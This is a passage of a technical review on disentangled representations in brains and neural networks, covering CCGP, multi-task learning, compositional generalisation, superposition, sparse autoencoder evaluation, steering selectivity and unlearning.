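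The results of the two kinds of test differed most after the image appeared. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a readout for context trained on all conditions was then about 90% accurate, while CCGP was at chance. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the response to the image and about 0.88 after it, higher than a perfectly factorised code with the same CCGP would give. The geometry was therefore closer to the toy code with the extra XOR coordinate than to the plain separate code.

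CCGP for context was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each frontal area. Bernardi and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decoding accuracy, which showed no significant drop. But its estimated drops were not much smaller (0.07, 0.06 and 0.05), and their margins of error were far larger. The data link the geometry to behaviour but don't show that CCGP predicts mistakes better than ordinary decoding does. The monkeys had also met every condition many times, so the conditions were new only in the sense that the decoder hadn't been trained on them.

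The same analysis worked on an artificial network that classified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. In its last hidden layer, linear readouts could separate the digits almost perfectly for all 35 ways of splitting them into two equal groups. Only the two splits the network had learned to output had a CCGP significantly above chance.

*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) applied the approach to single-neuron recordings from the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgical patients. The hippocampus began to represent several task variables in an abstract format once patients had learned to infer the hidden rule. Learning had a similar effect in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. Early on, neurons that distinguished two contexts when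 the colours were blue and green tended not to do so when the colours were pink and khaki (a correlation of −0.15). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a readout trained on one pair of colours worked on the other.

The human brain also has a partial counterpart to the XOR code. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, a classifier learned to tell from hippocampal activity whether a person's own position was on the left or right of the screen. When applied to the position of the prey the person was chasing, it was 73% accurate. For the prey the person was ignoring, it was only 32% accurate, significantly below chance, because the hippocampus encoded that prey's position along a similar direction with the sign reversed. Reversing the classifier's answers for the ignored prey would make it 68% accurate, but this requires knowing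 when to reverse them.

### Learning many tasks at once

The digit network suggests that a variable becomes abstract when a network needs it for its output. Johnston and Fusi (2023) tested this with five continuous factors in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They scrambled the factors into an input of about 200 dimensions from which readouts did not generalise. They then trained a network to answer P yes/no questions about each input, each about whether the five factor values lay on a given side of a randomly placed flat boundary.

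Johnston and Fusi trained readouts of the network's code on one half of the range of factor values and tested them on the other half. When the network was trained on one question, its code collapsed to a single dimension. With eight questions, a classifier for a new question was more than 90% accurate in the held-out half, and with nine, a linear regression recovered the factors' values there with an R² above 0.8. The network was trained only on yes/no answers, so it had learned these values from many overlapping distinctions.

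Johnston and Fusi explain this with a simplified network whose output is linear. If x holds the factors, A holds the boundaries and r(x) is the code, the loss for one input is

L = ½ Σᵢ [sign(Ax) − W r(x)]ᵢ².

The best code is a linear transformation of the correct answers, sign(Ax). The answers all depend on the same five factors, so they are correlated and vary mainly along about min(P, 5) dimensions. Training strengthens those dimensions of the code until they dominate it.

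The result depends on the questions having the factors in common. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space of factors into a grid and assigned each cell a random answer, the network did not learn an abstract code, because answers to different grid questions had almost nothing in common. But when training also included 15 ordinary questions, the code remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid questions. The boundaries also point in random directions, so this kind of training can recover the space that the factors span but gives no reason to call one set of directions in that space the true factors.

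*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) turned the idea into a theorem about networks that receive noisy evidence over time. At each of t steps, the network receives a distorted version of the true factors x* plus Gaussian noise of size σ. It must report the correct probability of "yes" for each question. The theorem requires some noise and at least as many questions as factors, whose boundaries together cover every direction.

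The proof uses the network's uncertainty. Let μ be the best estimate of the factors from the evidence so far. If question i asks whether cᵢ · x* exceeds bᵢ, where cᵢ has length 1, the correct probability Yᵢ reveals how far μ is from the boundary:

cᵢ · μ = bᵢ + (σ/√t) Φ⁻¹(Yᵢ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ/√t is 0.2 and there are two factors. A probability of 0.84 that x₁ is above 0 puts the estimate one standard deviation past the boundary, so μ₁ = 0.2. A probability of 0.5 that 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is above 0 puts it exactly on the boundary, so μ₂ = −0.15. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would reveal only the side.

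A network that answers every question correctly must therefore hold the estimate μ in the state from which it computes its answers. If it computes probabilities with the usual S-shaped function, μ is also approximately a linear function of that state. When there are many more questions than factors, the directions for different factors become perpendicular. Vafidis and colleagues report that small recurrent networks behaved as predicted, and that the directions became perpendicular with fewer questions in GPT-2-style transformers. The theorem applies to the final state of a network that does its tasks nearly perfectly, and does not cover how earlier layers arrange the factors. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) also found, on synthetic datasets, that training one shared network on several tasks seemed to encourage disentanglement.

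### Combinations the encoder has never seen

CCGP tests a readout on conditions left out of its training, but the network that produced the code has normally been trained on all of them. A harder test leaves those conditions out of the network's training too. Many researchers expected networks with disentangled codes to pass this test, because a network that represents colour and shape separately should be able to handle a familiar shape in a new colour.

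Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, found that whether a model generalises to new combinations of factors depends on how much is missing from training. Their easiest condition leaves out one combination of all the factors, such as a heart of one size and orientation at one place. A harder one leaves out every picture with a certain combination of some factors, such as all squares on the right-hand side. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) recounts that VAEs with highly disentangled codes succeeded in the first condition but failed in the second. Earlier studies had reported successes, but possibly only because they left out very few combinations.

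Montero and colleagues then took the encoder out of the test by giving the decoder perfectly disentangled codes, and the outcome was the same. They conclude that disentangling improves interpretability and helps models learn some tasks from fewer examples, but is not enough for the harder kinds of generalisation. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) also reports that the early successes were not robust. Mahon and colleagues' tests on new combinations suggest the same, although their SNC score helped predict which codes would do better.

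The toy pictures show how a well-separated code can fail. Suppose training includes every picture except the large square on the right. An encoder could learn a first coordinate that is 1 only when the square is large and on the left. This coordinate matches size perfectly on the three training pictures, so nothing in the training data favours learning size instead, and any disentanglement score computed from those pictures will be the same as if the coordinate encoded size. On the fourth picture the coordinate is 0, so the large square is wrongly encoded as small.

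The decoder has the same problem. Even if the encoder correctly gives the missing picture the code (1, 1), the decoder was never trained to draw a picture from that code. It may have learned separate rules for size and position, which together give the right picture, or it may have learned what to draw for each of the three codes used in training.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested in *Lost in Latent Space* whether the encoder or the decoder causes failures on new combinations of factors. When models failed, their encoders also put the new combinations in the wrong part of the latent space. Models succeeded when training left out few examples, or when the factors in the missing combinations affected separate parts of the picture. For instance, a wall's colour and a ball's colour affect different pixels, so the network doesn't have to learn how they interact, whereas an object's shape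 and rotation jointly determine its outline.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) examined how the failure arises in the decoder. Networks had to draw a bright spot at a given horizontal and vertical position, so their input was already disentangled. They still failed in regions missing from training, because later layers mixed the two positions again and the networks blended pictures they had memorised. A disentanglement score for one layer cannot detect such mixing in the layers after it. The networks did much better when the architecture or the training data forced them to turn each position into pixels separately.

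It may therefore be better to test generalisation directly on a small task. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 VAE-based codes and more than 10,000 control policies for a simulated robot. How well a code generalised on a simple proxy task reliably predicted how well the policies built on it generalised to unfamiliar conditions. Choosing codes this way takes much less computation than training a policy on each. Many policies were also surprisingly robust, even when transferred from simulation to a real robot.

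### Fractured and entangled networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that the problem affects the whole network. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce both faults, even in networks whose outputs are perfect. The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, in which the network has one mechanism for each concept and reuses it wherever the concept applies.

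The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Running a network on every pixel shows everything it can do and gives a picture of what each neuron does. On the website Picbreeder, people repeatedly chose the pictures they liked while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

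Kumar and colleagues converted an evolved network that draws a skull into standard layers, then used gradient descent to train a copy with random initial weights to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but the networks represent them differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and single neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network might narrow the mouth or close an eye, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

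Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network holds the same features in a rotated form, as the rotated toy code does, because the network's neurons contain fine patterns that look little like a skull. The contrast also remained when they looked along the principal components of the activations and when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes.

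The comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference. The evolved network grew from a small one, produced symmetric images long before it produced a skull, and descended from networks that people selected because they found them interesting. Kumar and colleagues suspect that learning symmetry before the skull matters most. They cite a study in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it was given a finished picture as its target.

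The evidence for the same faults in large models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, in three trials out of three. This suggests separate mechanisms for one concept. GPT-4 did not make the mistake, but they argue that the fracture may remain despite the better behaviour. The skull example shows that this is possible, but it means that correct answers cannot count against the hypothesis, so settling the question would require evidence from inside the models.

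Several papers from 2026 tested whether the evolved networks are as exceptional as they look. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. One of the resulting networks drew a skull. It usually still drew something like a skull when its weights were changed, so it was less fractured than the network trained by gradient descent. But no weight neatly controlled a feature such as the mouth or the eyes.

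Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, attribute much of the difference to wiring. They repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons were noticeably more symmetric. Three standard ways of pruning to the same size did not have this effect, and the benefit peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture. The paper scores a network by the share of its weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the picture. This score partly measures robustness, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes as easily as one that controls a single feature.

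In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, changed the training objective instead. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for activations it could easily reconstruct. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular neurons.

They also tried the method on division modulo 97, where a transformer learns from some pairs of numbers and is then tested on new combinations. Networks often solve the training problems long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. In one run with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer learned the training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen ones. The fastest version of the new method typically cut the number of steps by a factor of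 about 12, and by more than 100 when neither network used weight decay. These figures count only the transformer's training steps, not the autoencoder's training. The results are evidence that regular activations help a network generalise, but activations can be regular without being separated, because the rotated toy code is as easy to compress as the separate code.

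## Tests on the concepts inside language models

Nobody has a list of the true factors for a language model trained on ordinary text. The transformers that represented five hidden processes separately were easier to test because researchers had designed those processes. In a language model, researchers must first find the parts of the internal representation that correspond to concepts such as tense or sentiment. They can then test whether they can read and change each part separately. A featurizer is a function that splits the representation into such parts. Some are readouts trained on labelled examples, and others, such as sparse autoencoders, need no labels.

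### More concepts than coordinates

If each coordinate carries at most one factor, a code can't hold more factors than it has coordinates. A layer of a small language model has a few thousand coordinates, and the model probably represents many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the code, and these directions overlap.

For example, two coordinates can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The code for a text is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, and a concept is read as present if the dot product of the code with its direction is positive. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and if the first two are present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both readings are correct. But if all three are present, the directions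 cancel and the code is (0, 0), the same as when none are. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a toy network that compresses n features into m coordinates and then estimates the features from those coordinates. If the network represents no more than m features, their directions can all be at right angles to each other. The directions must overlap when it represents more, and it may still leave some features out.

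The evidence from large models is less direct, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in them as a hypothesis. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), whether a layer holds more features than dimensions depends on the list of features, the error allowed and the type of readout. The number of features in a sparse autoencoder doesn't show whether the layer holds more features than dimensions, because the person training the autoencoder chooses that number.

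### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a model's code c as a longer vector a, whose entries are called features, and then rebuilds the code from it:

a = ReLU(Wc + b) and ĉ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b′,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The encoder weights W determine when each feature is active, and the direction dⱼ is what feature j adds to the rebuilt code. Training adjusts both to minimise

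‖c − ĉ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …).

The second term is needed because many sets of feature values can usually rebuild the same code. In the example with three directions, the feature values (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) give the same code, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel. The penalty is smaller for the first set, whose entries add up to 1 instead of 2.5. Other SAEs limit the number of active features directly. TopK, for instance, keeps only the k largest.

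Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 73,728 features, 32 times the number of coordinates in the layer, and between 80 and 320 were active at a time. To find out what a feature represents, researchers usually give a language model passages that activate the feature and ask for a description. The training objective doesn't include concepts, so features will match concepts only if concepts happen to give the sparsest accurate description of the code.

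### Copying one attribute between inputs

Interchange tests, like the causal abstraction experiments described earlier, check whether a model uses a concept by copying part of the code from one input to another and looking at the model's answer. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned this into a test of disentanglement. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. To test a part of the code that supposedly holds a city's continent:

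1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record that part of the code at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", replacing the same part of the code with the recorded values. The answer should change from Europe to Asia.
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The Cause score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes to the new value, and the Iso score is the share in which other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two, so an edit that leaves every attribute unchanged scores about 50%.

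Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on entities and on prompts that the featurizers had not been trained on.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole code | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear readout | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

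Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the code and learns which directions to copy so that the target attribute changes. The multi-task version is also trained to leave the other attributes alone, and it has an advantage partly because its training objective matches the test. The two methods that find features without labels scored no better than making no edit. The SAE may have scored poorly partly because it rebuilds the code imperfectly, which can disturb other attributes.

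All five methods that used labels had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, especially country and language, and latitude and longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of how the model organises its knowledge. However, some failures may be reasonable, because a country determines its continent. A city moved to Japan can't remain in Europe, so a model that changes both answers may be making the correct inference from the edit. The circuit example raised the same difficulty, since the circuit's voltage can't change while its current and resistance stay fixed.

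### Four concepts in generated sentences

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that score well on disentanglement also give separate control. They used an artificial grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for four concepts:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
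- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

One study controlled the correlation between two concepts by repeating sentences with certain combinations, such as positive sentences about science. It ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained linear readouts and several types of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the models' internal representations. One type, the SSAE, learns from the differences between the representations of paired sentences.

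The first measure was a version of MCC that used the feature that correlated best with each value of a concept. Linear readouts did best until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. Among the SAEs, SSAE and TopK generally did best. SAEs that other researchers had trained on large collections of ordinary text did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences. Gemma's SAEs have more features than there are test sentences, which can inflate MCC, so the comparison with a randomly initialised SAE was a useful check.

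None of the MCC scores was close to perfect, and the DCI scores suggest this was because each concept was spread over several SAE features, which made completeness (C) low. Disentanglement (D), informativeness (I) and explicitness (E) were high for every SAE, as most features responded to only one concept and simple readouts could recover each concept from the features. Adding features typically improved a readout until it had about ten.

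From the high D, Mueller and colleagues expected that steering a feature would affect only its own concept. They expected any failures to come from low C, with a single feature having too little effect on its target. To test this, they took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in training. They then used readouts at the model's last layer to measure the change Δ in the log-odds of every concept value. The selectivity of feature i is

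|Δᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼ|,

where Δᵢ is the change in its intended value and the sum covers all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the mean, with the best feature in brackets.

| SAE | Correlation in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
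| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering moved the intended concepts, but it also moved others. At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects across seven to nine concept values add up to four times the intended effect, so the average side effect is about half the size of the intended one. At a selectivity of 0.84, the average side effect is around 15% of the intended one. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make selectivity worse.

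Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. The change in a concept's log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each feature alone, with an R² between 0.98 and 1. The features therefore hardly interacted, even though each affected several concepts.

### Why the scores missed the side effects

D, C, I and E depend only on when the features are active. Steering also depends on the directions dⱼ, which don't affect these scores. Shuffling the directions among the features would leave all four scores the same, but steering the "past tense" feature might then change the sentiment. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the features that best detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that best control it in the output.

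The effects of steering two features can add up exactly even when one feature also changes the other's concept. If the layers after the edit are roughly linear, adding an amount α of direction dᵢ to the code changes the log-odds of concept j by α(wⱼ · dᵢ), where wⱼ is the direction that affects concept j in the output. The effects of two features then add whatever their directions, but feature i has no side effect on concept j only if dᵢ and wⱼ are at right angles. For example, one feature might raise the log-odds of "science" by 2 and of "past tense" by 1, while another raises "past tense" by 3. Steering both raises "past tense" by 4, exactly as predicted, even though the first feature is not selective. An R² near 1 is therefore evidence that the network responds almost linearly to the edits, but not that each feature affects only its own concept.

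The study is limited to four concepts, each with a few distinct values, in sentences from an artificial grammar that vary much less than ordinary text. Setting a feature to five times its highest activation may produce codes that never occur in normal use, so gentler edits might have been more selective. The selectivity scores also come from readouts of the last layer instead of from text that the model wrote. Still, the high I and E mean that the features largely meet Bengio's condition, since simple readouts can select each concept. The steering results are a counterexample to the further assumption that such features also allow each concept to be controlled separately.

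### Can the benchmarks be trusted?

Researchers usually use SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes a version of RAVEL, to compare SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of its measures by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking them during training, and, where possible, applying them to SAEs trained on artificial data with known features.

Two of the measures, both meant to test whether features isolate concepts, failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the readout for that class more than the readouts for other classes. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a readout trained on examples where two concepts always occur together. It then deletes the features for the unwanted concept and measures how much of the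 readout's bias disappears.

On the artificial data, SCR scored a perfect SAE, whose features were exactly the true ones, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When SCR was set to delete 500 features, the rank correlation between its score and how well an SAE had recovered the true directions was −0.64. With the same setting on Gemma-2-2B, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse.

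RAVEL's overall score was steady, with a standard deviation of 0.001 over five repeats, although its Cause score varied by 0.019. Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL requires a real language model. The most reliable measure tests how well a few features predict the labels in 113 datasets, but even this measure did not reliably distinguish variants of the same type of SAE.

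An SAE can still easily achieve a steady score without learning the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training the rest. In one version, they fixed the directions dⱼ. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, so training could change only the thresholds and directions. In a third, each direction could move, but its cosine with its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or higher.

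The third version nearly matched fully trained SAEs. Its features were almost as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90), and its RAVEL score was as good or better. However, a cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so this version could still learn a good deal. The versions with fully fixed parts are a better test of what random features can do, and they did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance in the code, against 85% for a trained SAE, and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on RAVEL, against 0.72 to 0.74. Since an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, they lost roughly 40–70% of the trained SAE's advantage over doing nothing. On predicting concepts from a single feature, though, the SAE with fixed directions matched the trained one at 0.70. With so many features, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

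Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial codes that packed 3,200 known features into 100 coordinates, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore rebuild a code fairly well from the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not as proof that SAEs cannot work.

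An average that counts every feature equally can also make an SAE look better than it is in use. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The features that contributed most were harder to describe than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

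### Do the same features come back?

If the features are real parts of the model, training another SAE on the same data should find them again. Chanin cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features are shared between runs that differ only in their random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. A feature counted as recurring in another run if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some feature in that run. The earlier study also compared the encoder weights, which may explain part of the difference.

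The average combines many features that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that recurred in almost none. The unstable features mattered much less than the stable ones. Removing them did little harm to the rebuilt code or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. They tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Still, the unstable features from different runs spanned similar subspaces, so they were not simply noise. The runs differed in the axes within a subspace, much as the separate and rotated toy codes do.

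The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and direction both closely matched those of a single feature in the reference SAE. The table gives the proportion of shared features for Gemma-2-2B.

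| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Many benchmark scores were close to the reference even with the smaller amounts of data, and more data did not consistently improve them. Looser matches could be misleading. In one moderately similar pair, one feature's description mentioned cancer and other medical topics, while the other's mentioned mathematical expressions and code. The experiment did not compare SAEs that differed only in their seeds, so its percentages are not comparable with the 30% and 75% above. It still suggests that researchers who make claims about individual features should retrain the SAE and check that those features reappear.

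### Features designed to be stable or separate

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when two training runs must give the same result. They proved that learning the same directions is not enough, because for some sets of directions, two encoders can rebuild the code equally well while activating different features. Their remedy is to require directions that are active together to be nearly at right angles. Formally, for every vector a that uses only features active in either of two observed inputs,

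(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖²,

with δ close to 0. Three directions 120 degrees apart do badly on this test. If two features are both 1, ‖a‖² is 2 but the squared length of their sum is only 1, so δ is at least 0.5. If all three can be active, the sum can be zero and δ is at least 1.

The paper's identifiable SAE also lets features take negative values, so it doesn't need separate features for opposite directions. It was more stable than a standard TopK SAE and rebuilt the code more accurately. But as with other codes, agreement between runs does not guarantee that the features match the true concepts.

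Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried instead to make features separately controllable. They proved that, in a simplified linear model, the average squared overlap between directions limits how much an edit to one feature can distort the output. They then penalised this overlap while training an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The overlap cannot be zero when there are more directions than coordinates. With 65,536 directions in the layer's 2,304 coordinates, the typical size of the cosine between two directions must be at least about 0.02. For three directions in two coordinates, it must be at least 0.5, which is the value when the directions are 120 degrees apart.

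After inserting the SAE into the language model, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned the model around it without reducing its accuracy on mathematical word problems. In one example, they replaced a feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model solved the problem correctly for "Aquaman". They report that the penalty made such edits more isolated. But because they changed the model as well as the SAE, the result shows only that a model can be adapted to use nearly perpendicular features, not that ordinary models already do. Mueller and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, since making features perpendicular to one another does not guarantee that each is perpendicular to the directions that control other concepts in the output.

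### Removing knowledge from a model

Entanglement should also make it harder to remove knowledge from a model without damaging the rest. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this by varying how separately a model stored its knowledge of biology. The study trained six small language models on the English Wikipedia. In a share of the training that ranged from 0 to 100%, biology articles updated only a small reserved set of weights in each layer, and the model processed some of the other articles with those weights switched off.

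To measure entanglement, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the last layer's code over each passage and compared the points for biology with those for unrelated topics. By all three of their measures, the two groups of points moved apart as the share of special training increased. They then used three standard methods to remove knowledge from every model and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third, it was only 1.3 times smaller, and the margins of error overlapped.

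The data and the removal methods were the same for all six models, so they cannot explain the difference. But the special training may have changed more than entanglement. It also concentrated knowledge of biology in particular weights, which might itself make removal easier. The measures compare whole domains of text, not factors such as tense or sentiment. Two domains can form well-separated clouds even if the code mixes every factor within each domain. The study therefore supports separating subjects that someone may later want to remove, but it does not test disentanglement in Bengio's sense.
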